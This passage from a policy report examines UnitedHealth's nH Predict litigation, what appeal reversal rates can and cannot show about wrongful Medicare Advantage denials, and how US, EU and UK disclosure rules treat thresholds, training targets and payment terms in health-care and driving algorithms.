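That is about a seventh of the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. Both inputs are invented, and the effect on deaths could easily be ten times smaller, which would make the refusal look reasonable on this measure. The measure also leaves out the value of walking again, which is why many of these patients are in the facility.

The forecast may reflect earlier decisions about money. Traditional Medicare pays in full for the first 20 days in a skilled nursing facility, then charges the patient for each additional day. Some past patients presumably went home on day 20 because they couldn't afford day 21. A model that learns from their stays would predict 20 days for similar patients, much as the risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited rated patients as healthier when less had been spent on their care. If insurers shorten stays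 by ending coverage and those stays are added to the database, later forecasts could get even shorter. No one outside the company knows whether this has happened with nH Predict.

### The 90% error rate

Press reports and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

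At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. The other 99,800 denials would go unreviewed, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of them were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong.

Patients with a strong case, a determined family or a helpful doctor are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate may overstate the share of all denials that were wrong. A 90% reversal rate would result if half of all denials were wrong and wrong denials were nine times as likely to be appealed as correct ones. It would also result if only 10% were wrong and those were 81 times as likely to be appealed. People may also give up on strong cases because they are ill or confused, so the reversal rate could in principle understate the share of wrong denials instead.

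The 0.2% figure looks low. Potter reports that across all Medicare Advantage plans, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of denied authorization requests in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. Those figures mostly concern requests made before treatment. Patients already in a nursing facility often get only two days' notice that their coverage will end and have to appeal to an outside reviewer almost immediately, so fewer may appeal in time. The plaintiffs also cite a reversal rate of over 80% for prior-authorization denials. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth replies that this allegation appears to rely on data for the whole market.

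A reversal on appeal does not measure the software's accuracy either. nH Predict forecasts how many days a patient will need, and its error is the difference between that forecast and the number actually needed. Appeal reviewers decide whether the patient met Medicare's rules on the day coverage stopped. They may also reverse a decision because the facility sent records that the first reviewer never had.

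### Sampling the denials instead

Investigators can avoid the selection problem by reviewing a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed them. The inspector general of the federal health department did this for the 2022 report that found wrongful denials at Medicare Advantage insurers. The sample contained 250 prior-authorization denials from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest insurers. Physicians and coding experts reviewed the files and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules. The sample was small and covered every kind of treatment, so it gives no separate error rate for nursing stays or for any one company's software.

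In June 2026 the inspector general looked at nursing facilities specifically, but counted appeals instead of reviewing files. The data covered requests in June 2024 at 19 parent companies with 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage. The insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients or providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

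These figures are more informative than the lawsuit's because many more people appealed. Of 1,200 denials, about 216 were appealed and about 205 were reversed. If a reversal means the denial was wrong, at least 17% of all denials were wrong, even if every unappealed denial was right. The table shows how the overall error rate depends on the unappealed denials.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Overall error rate, lawsuit's figures | Overall error rate, inspector general's figures |
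|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 17% |
| 13% | 13% | 28% |
| 50% | 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% |

AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general's finding, based on the reversals, that some patients "were initially denied medically necessary care". It also reports the inspector general's concern about denials that nobody appealed. To find out how many of those denials were wrong, investigators would have to read a random sample of the files, as they did in 2022.

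The companies' denial rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Differences among their members could hardly explain a gap of more than fiftyfold, so the companies probably apply very different standards to the same Medicare rule.

A companion study covered two costlier kinds of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for either, so by the company's account, the highest denial rates are for care where the tool isn't used.

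### What the Senate found

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had access to insurers' internal documents. Its staff obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority's staff, concentrates on care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this care rose every year:

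| Year | Share of requests UnitedHealthcare denied |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% |
| 2020 | 10.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% |
| 2022 | 22.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. CVS kept its denial rate for post-acute care fairly stable over the period but required authorization for 57.5% more requests, so the number of denials grew. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS each denied post-acute requests about three times as often as requests in general, and Humana did so more than 16 times as often.

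The timing fits the plaintiffs' theory, since naviHealth started work for UnitedHealthcare in the middle of 2019. The ninefold increase is the most relevant because UnitedHealth uses the tool for stays in skilled nursing facilities. But naviHealth brought its own reviewers, training and management as well as nH Predict, so we can't tell from denial rates how much of the increase came from the software and how much from a stricter company. The pandemic also disrupted hospital discharges soon afterwards. In addition, the rates cover requests for authorization, while most of the named plaintiffs lost coverage partway through a stay.

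The documents are better evidence of intent than the rates. CVS calculated that denying requests for inpatient care had saved it more than $660 million in 2018. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model to correct its mistakes before patients complained. It could also use the model to avoid only the denials it would have to reverse, in which case a falling reversal rate would not show that the remaining denials were justified. The subcommittee did not show that UnitedHealthcare used a model in either way.

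After the inspector general's 2026 reports, two senators from opposite parties wrote to the same three insurers asking for more records, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office.

### What is left of the lawsuit

The families sued in November 2023. On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the Medicare Act overrides state law on the matters they raised. A state-law claim that a patient deserved more days of care, or that the insurer's review was unreasonable, would require the court to decide questions that Congress left to Medicare's rules and appeals.

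Two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. In its plan documents, UnitedHealthcare promises that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care. The court can ask whether the company kept that promise without deciding how much care anyone needed. In June 2025 Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the plan documents.

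UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians. The court refused. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins listed what the company must hand over:

- documents on how nH Predict works, its development goals and expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions
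- records of how UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool
- pay and performance records for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care, back to November 2017
- any savings on post-acute care that UnitedHealth projected when it bought naviHealth
- documents from government investigations of how it used AI to assess this care.

The company does not have to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind nH Predict. Elkins was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim.

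The court later gave UnitedHealth until 29 April to finish. By then the company had turned over more than 60,000 pages in the case, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*.

The plaintiffs still need permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. Their motion for class certification was originally due on 18 September 2026. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December. It also set UnitedHealth's response for March 2027 and the trial-ready date for around 6 December 2027. On 1 September, Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose further extensions, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Another scheduling order followed on 18 September, so the 31 December deadline may also have been pushed back. As of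 mid-October, the docket kept by Georgetown Law listed no later ruling, and none at all on class certification or on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action.

### Whether a physician decided

Not having the source code may matter less than it seems. If STAT's account is right, the life-cost parameter was the 1% target set for employees, which would appear in performance reviews, training slides and emails rather than in the program. The court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce such records. Documents on expected savings could also show how many days of care the company planned to avoid and how much it thought each day was worth.

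Patients' records could test the plaintiffs' theory directly. Looking only at cases that reached a physician, an expert could check whether patients past the discharge date nH Predict gave them were more likely to lose coverage than patients in similar condition who were not. A frequent match between the predicted date and the date coverage ended would not by itself show that physicians followed the software. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use the forecast to schedule reviews, so denials would cluster around the predicted date even if every physician judged independently.

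Much of this evidence may never become public. Insurers can ask a court to seal commercially sensitive documents, and the docket already shows disputes over sealing. A settlement before trial would leave most of the evidence in the lawyers' files.

A verdict could also leave open how much care UnitedHealth's decisions gave up to save money, which is what a life-cost parameter describes, because the legal question is who made those decisions. Suppose a physician reads a patient's whole file, applies Medicare's rules and ends coverage on day 17. If that counts as a physician's decision, UnitedHealth kept its promise, even if the case reached the physician on day 17 because a coordinator was trying to meet a target. The promise also mentions clinical staff, so the company could argue that a nurse who followed the forecast was still making the decision. If the software made the decisions, UnitedHealth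 broke the contract, even if the software allowed every patient a week more than they needed.

The plaintiffs' main method of calculating damages is even further removed from patients' health. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the kind of review they had paid for. UnitedHealth has added the defence that courts may not second-guess rates filed with a regulator. If a jury decided that proper review was worth $5 a month, a member would get $60 for a year's cover, while refusing two weeks in a nursing facility at $500 a day would save the insurer $7,000. The plaintiffs have also proposed ordinary compensation for the breach as an alternative, which could be much larger. Under the overpayment theory, the court would have to price physician review without considering how the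 missing days of care affected patients.

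## What disclosure rules make visible

The families suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to get the company's staff targets and projected savings. A disclosure law could make such a lawsuit unnecessary if it covered the training target, the threshold, the weights and the payment terms, which usually fix a life-cost parameter. The table shows which of these each existing rule requires someone to disclose.

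| Rule | Training target | Threshold | Weights | Payment terms | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labels for predictive tools in health records, ending 28 December 2026 | Partly | No | No | Only who funded the tool | Hospitals that use the software |
| US anti-discrimination duty on patient care tools | No | No | No | No | Nobody, unless the government investigates |
| Medicare Advantage coverage rules | No | No | No | No | The public, but only the medical criteria |
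| US prior-authorization statistics | No | No | No | No | The public, but only totals |
| California's SB 1120 | On inspection | On inspection | On inspection | Not mentioned | State regulators |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | Probably | Partly | No | Regulators, with a summary for the public |
| UK register of government algorithms | Partly | No | No | No | The public |
| US crash reporting | No | No | No | No | The road-safety agency and, in part, the public |
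| UK Automated Vehicles Act | If ministers ask | If ministers ask | If ministers ask | Not mentioned | Ministers and inspectors |

### Labels on hospital software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the programme that certifies electronic record systems. ONC (2024) revised the programme's rules on software that supports medical decisions. From January 2025, developers of certified systems had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and what risks it carries.

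The label also had to describe the tool's output. If Optum's risk score had come with a label stating that it predicted spending, a hospital committee might well have asked why it was using the score to find the sickest patients. But the rule would probably not have covered that score. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*, the rule applied to tools supplied by the record system's own developer and generally not to those from other companies. It would not have covered Kaiser's alert either, because Kaiser built the alert for itself.

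No label would have included the threshold either, since each hospital normally picks its own. The hospital already knows that number, but its patients don't, and the rule gave them no right to see anything.

Developers also complied rather loosely. *Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements* examined what 35 developers had published about the risks of their tools and how they managed those risks. All 35 were certified, but their reports were inconsistent and often incomplete. The certification programme also requires developers to test their products in real use. *Meaningfully meeting the interoperability mandate* found that the largest developers generally did not report meaningful results on the transfer of patient records. It suggests that the certifying bodies checked the reports for completeness but not quality.

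Still, the labels probably improved on what hospitals had before. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, combined 15 sets of guidelines into a list of 220 items that a model's documentation might include. They then read the documentation for 12 deployed models from one vendor. The median model's documentation covered 39% of the items, and the gaps included tests at other hospitals and checks for fairness.

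### The repeal

ONC is now abolishing the labels. It published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and most of the rule takes effect on 28 December (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). The original proposal (discussed in California Attorney General, 2026) would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the labels entirely. Certification will also no longer require developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

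ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients and that the cost of producing the labels discouraged investment. It added that the safety of algorithms fell under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the anti-discrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic reports that most of the public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that each buyer will now have to investigate every product for itself.

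The commenters seem to have the better argument about readers, because a nurse responding to a sepsis alert has no use for a description of the training data. It is less clear that the intended readers read the disclosures. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of earlier research, cites a survey in which 47% of hospitals had not checked the accuracy of their models. It also cites a figure showing that only 44% tested for bias on their own patients.

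The whole rule, including many changes unrelated to AI, should save a net $108.1 million a year, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14.2 million, so the saving is worth about 7.6 lives a year. Even if dropping the labels produced the entire saving, it would not be worthwhile if the labels prevented eight deaths a year across all American hospitals. No one has shown that they prevented any, but they had been compulsory for less than two years.

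The FDA is a weak substitute. It never reviews many of the predictive tools in record systems because they don't count as medical devices, and the public learns little about the devices it does review. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had reported no safety assessment for 71.8% of devices and no bias assessment for 91.3%.

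The anti-discrimination rule, which implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, has a different gap. Since May 2025 it has required hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health money to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient care decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. They don't have to publish what they find. Optum's score did not use race as an input, so a hospital could have searched its tools as the rule describes and missed it. The general ban on discrimination would still have applied to the score, but somebody would first have had to discover the bias.

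### What insurers have to publish

Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base each coverage decision on the individual patient's circumstances. They must also publish any medical criteria they add to Medicare's. In February 2024, CMS told them that software may help with a decision, but that they cannot end coverage of a nursing stay based only on its predicted length. CMS later proposed further safeguards for AI but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

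These rules show doctors the medical criteria, which helps them write appeals. The rules don't cover a target such as naviHealth's 1%, because it is a goal for staff and not a medical criterion. A patient could read every document the insurer has to publish without learning that the target existed.

Under another CMS rule, Medicare Advantage plans and some other insurers had to publish their first annual prior-authorization statistics by 31 March 2026. For everything except drugs, insurers report what share of requests they approved and denied, what share they approved after an appeal, and how long decisions took. They don't have to break the rates down by treatment or disclose which decisions involved software.

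A changed threshold can easily go unnoticed in an insurer's overall denial rate. Suppose an insurer receives a million requests a year, denies 7% of them and sends 50,000 to a review company. The review company raises its cut-off for automatic approval, and its denial rate rises from 5% to 8%, as in the invented EviCore example. Another 1,500 patients are refused treatment, but the insurer's published denial rate only rises from 7% to 7.15%. Separate rates for each treatment and each review company would make the increase obvious, and insurers must already have the data.

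California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates the software more directly. An insurer may not let an algorithm deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and a physician or other qualified professional must make that decision. The insurer must keep written policies on how it uses and oversees the tool, review its performance periodically and let state regulators inspect it. An inspector could therefore ask for the threshold and the date of every change to it, though it's unclear whether any will, and the law doesn't require regulators to publish what they find. The law also doesn't cover many large employers' plans, which federal law exempts from state insurance rules.

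Other states have passed their own versions. Texas bars automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly" and lets its insurance commissioner audit them at any time. The ban probably wouldn't restrict EviCore's dial, because software that only approves requests makes no denials in the legal sense. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review each medical-necessity denial. Maryland makes insurers report whether they used AI in their denials, which would at least give researchers two groups to compare.

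### Europe's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act comes closest to directly requiring developers to disclose a life-cost parameter. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that sort emergency patients, set priorities for ambulances, or assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Developers of these systems must explain in technical documentation the main design choices, any trade-offs made in meeting the Act's requirements, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". An honest account of what Optum's score was designed to optimise for would have exposed its fault.

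Regulators can demand this documentation and the training data. They can also get the source code if they need it and other methods of checking have failed. The public gets much less, mainly a short description in an EU database. A person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it, but has no right to be told the threshold.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The EU published it on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). High-risk systems on the list now have until 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reports. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until somebody significantly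 changes their design, but public authorities get a fixed deadline instead.

The list does not closely match the trades in this report. It includes insurance pricing, although setting a premium does not normally sacrifice anyone's safety to save money. It also covers public bodies' decisions on who is eligible for health care, but it does not clearly cover software that a private insurer uses to refuse a treatment, which can lead to deaths.

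Britain's disclosure rules are lighter. Government departments, and national public bodies that deal directly with the public, are supposed to publish a record of each algorithm that significantly influences decisions about people. The record is supposed to explain what the tool is for, how it works, what data it uses and how people can appeal. The requirement is government policy but carries no legal penalty, and departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. The template has no specific field for a threshold or an exchange rate between cost and health, so a complete record could still contain much less than NICE publishes about its own method.

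### Crash reports and careful drivers

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars and driver-assistance systems. The reports include the place, the speed and any injuries. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the software version and their own account of the crash confidential. Researchers have used these reports to compare crash rates, but the reports don't show how often a company's cars pass cyclists too closely without hitting them.

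Recall law has revealed more about priorities, because a company that recalls a vehicle has to describe the defect. The public learned from a recall that Waymo's software had put courtesy to school buses ahead of the rule protecting children. But a company describes a fault only after somebody has noticed it, and the description covers only that fault.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. The government plans to have the scheme running in the second half of 2027. Ministers will be able to demand information from the company responsible for a vehicle, and a company that lies or withholds safety information can be prosecuted. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without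 assigning blame, much as the NTSB does.

The human standard sets a minimum level of safety, but not how much time a car should give up to exceed it. A carmaker could meet the standard even if it declined to halve the remaining risk by adding a second to every trip. Ministers could use the principles to ask for information about this trade-off between time and risk, and ideally they would, since the carmaker will have run the simulations anyway.

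### A doctor's signature

Lawmakers worried about algorithms in health insurance have mostly required a human to make coverage decisions. This has some value, because a physician can spot a fact that the software missed and a patient has somebody to hold responsible. But the number of denials also depends on which cases the company sends to the physician, how much time it allows for each, and what it rewards. The company can change all of these without breaking a rule about who makes the decision.

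Such a rule would probably have left both EviCore's dial and naviHealth's alleged staff target in place, and a physician's signature on a denial wouldn't reveal either.

The patients most affected by an alert threshold may have no human decision-maker. A law requiring a nurse to make the final decision on every Kaiser alert would change nothing for a patient with a 7% risk, because that risk doesn't trigger an alert.

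Human review could reveal a threshold's cost if the reviewers also saw some of the cases that the software passed over. Suppose 10,000 patients score below a hospital's cut-off. Nurses review a random 200 of them and find four who needed help, or 2%, so the software probably missed about 200 in all. If a review costs $100 and lowers the chance of death by 4 percentage points for a patient who needs help, reviewing everyone below the cut-off would cost

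$100 / (0.02 × 0.04) = $125,000 per death averted

The hospital would then know roughly what it was turning down. An estimate from only four cases would be unreliable, but hospitals could pool their results.

Insurers could do the same with denials by sending a random sample to outside physicians. A cheaper step is to keep records of the reviews. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals log the alerts their staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. A log of review times would have largely settled whether Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim.

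### The case for secrecy

Developers' most familiar objection to fuller disclosure is that it would give away trade secrets. A company may spend years collecting data and tuning a model, and a competitor could copy published weights for free. This is a good argument for withholding weights and source code, but a poor one for withholding thresholds. Kaiser's researchers published the 8% cut-off, and nobody could rebuild the program from it. Payment terms are commercially sensitive, since a rival could use them to undercut the price, but CMS published its payment formula for the WISeR pilot and still found six companies willing to take part. The magistrate judge in the UnitedHealth case made a similar distinction when she ordered the company to produce its goals and pay records but not its source code.

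The second objection is that people will cheat. A doctor who knew which answers pushed a request over the cut-off could give those answers even if they were false. In 2012, German investigators found that doctors at several transplant centres had manipulated patients' data to move them up the waiting list for livers, under a public allocation rule. Germany responded with stricter checks on the data and kept the rule public. That seems right for a scarce organ, where people have a strong claim to know why they are waiting. The case for hiding an exact cut-off is stronger for routine scans. But doctors gradually learn the cut-off from which requests are refused, and a published training target or payment contract gives them little help in cheating.

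The third objection is that people will misread the numbers, and the history of the Ford Pinto supports it. In 1973 two Ford employees analyzed a safety change meant to reduce fuel leaks when cars roll over. They estimated that, for vehicles across the American industry, the change would cost $137 million and bring benefits of $49.5 million, counting each of 180 deaths at $200,000, a value they took from NHTSA. When the memo came out, it became notorious as proof that Ford had decided to let Pinto drivers burn, but it did not address rear-end crashes, where the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous.

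Companies seem to have learned not to write such memos. The economist W. Kip Viscusi later found in experiments that mock jurors tended to punish a company more harshly if it had weighed costs against lives before a fatal accident. If a law required companies to disclose their value of a life, most would therefore leave the form blank. A better law would ask for things the software can't run without, like a threshold or a training target, and let outsiders calculate the value from those. Outsiders will sometimes get it wrong, as the supposed 90% error rate of nH Predict shows, but people misread that figure partly because UnitedHealth had published nothing better.

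### Letting auditors in

Giving auditors confidential access would address much of the concern about trade secrets and gaming. After signing an agreement not to reveal the code, an auditor could test the software on past cases and publish only the results, which would give competitors almost nothing they could copy. The results might be the share of each client's requests that an insurer's tool sends to review, or how many seconds a car's planner will delay a trip to avoid a given risk to a cyclist.

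Obermeyer and colleagues could publish freely because they had signed no agreement with the manufacturer. An auditor chosen and paid by the company may hesitate to publish a damaging result, and a regulator's auditor may lack the time or skill to find it. California's inspectors have the legal power to examine an insurer's algorithm, but they would need to know that a setting like the dial existed before they could ask for its history.

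Confidential audits also exclude the people with the most reason to examine an algorithm. Sarah Meredith needed only a public calculator to see how being younger affected a patient's liver score. A confidential audit could have found this only if the auditor had thought to try different ages.
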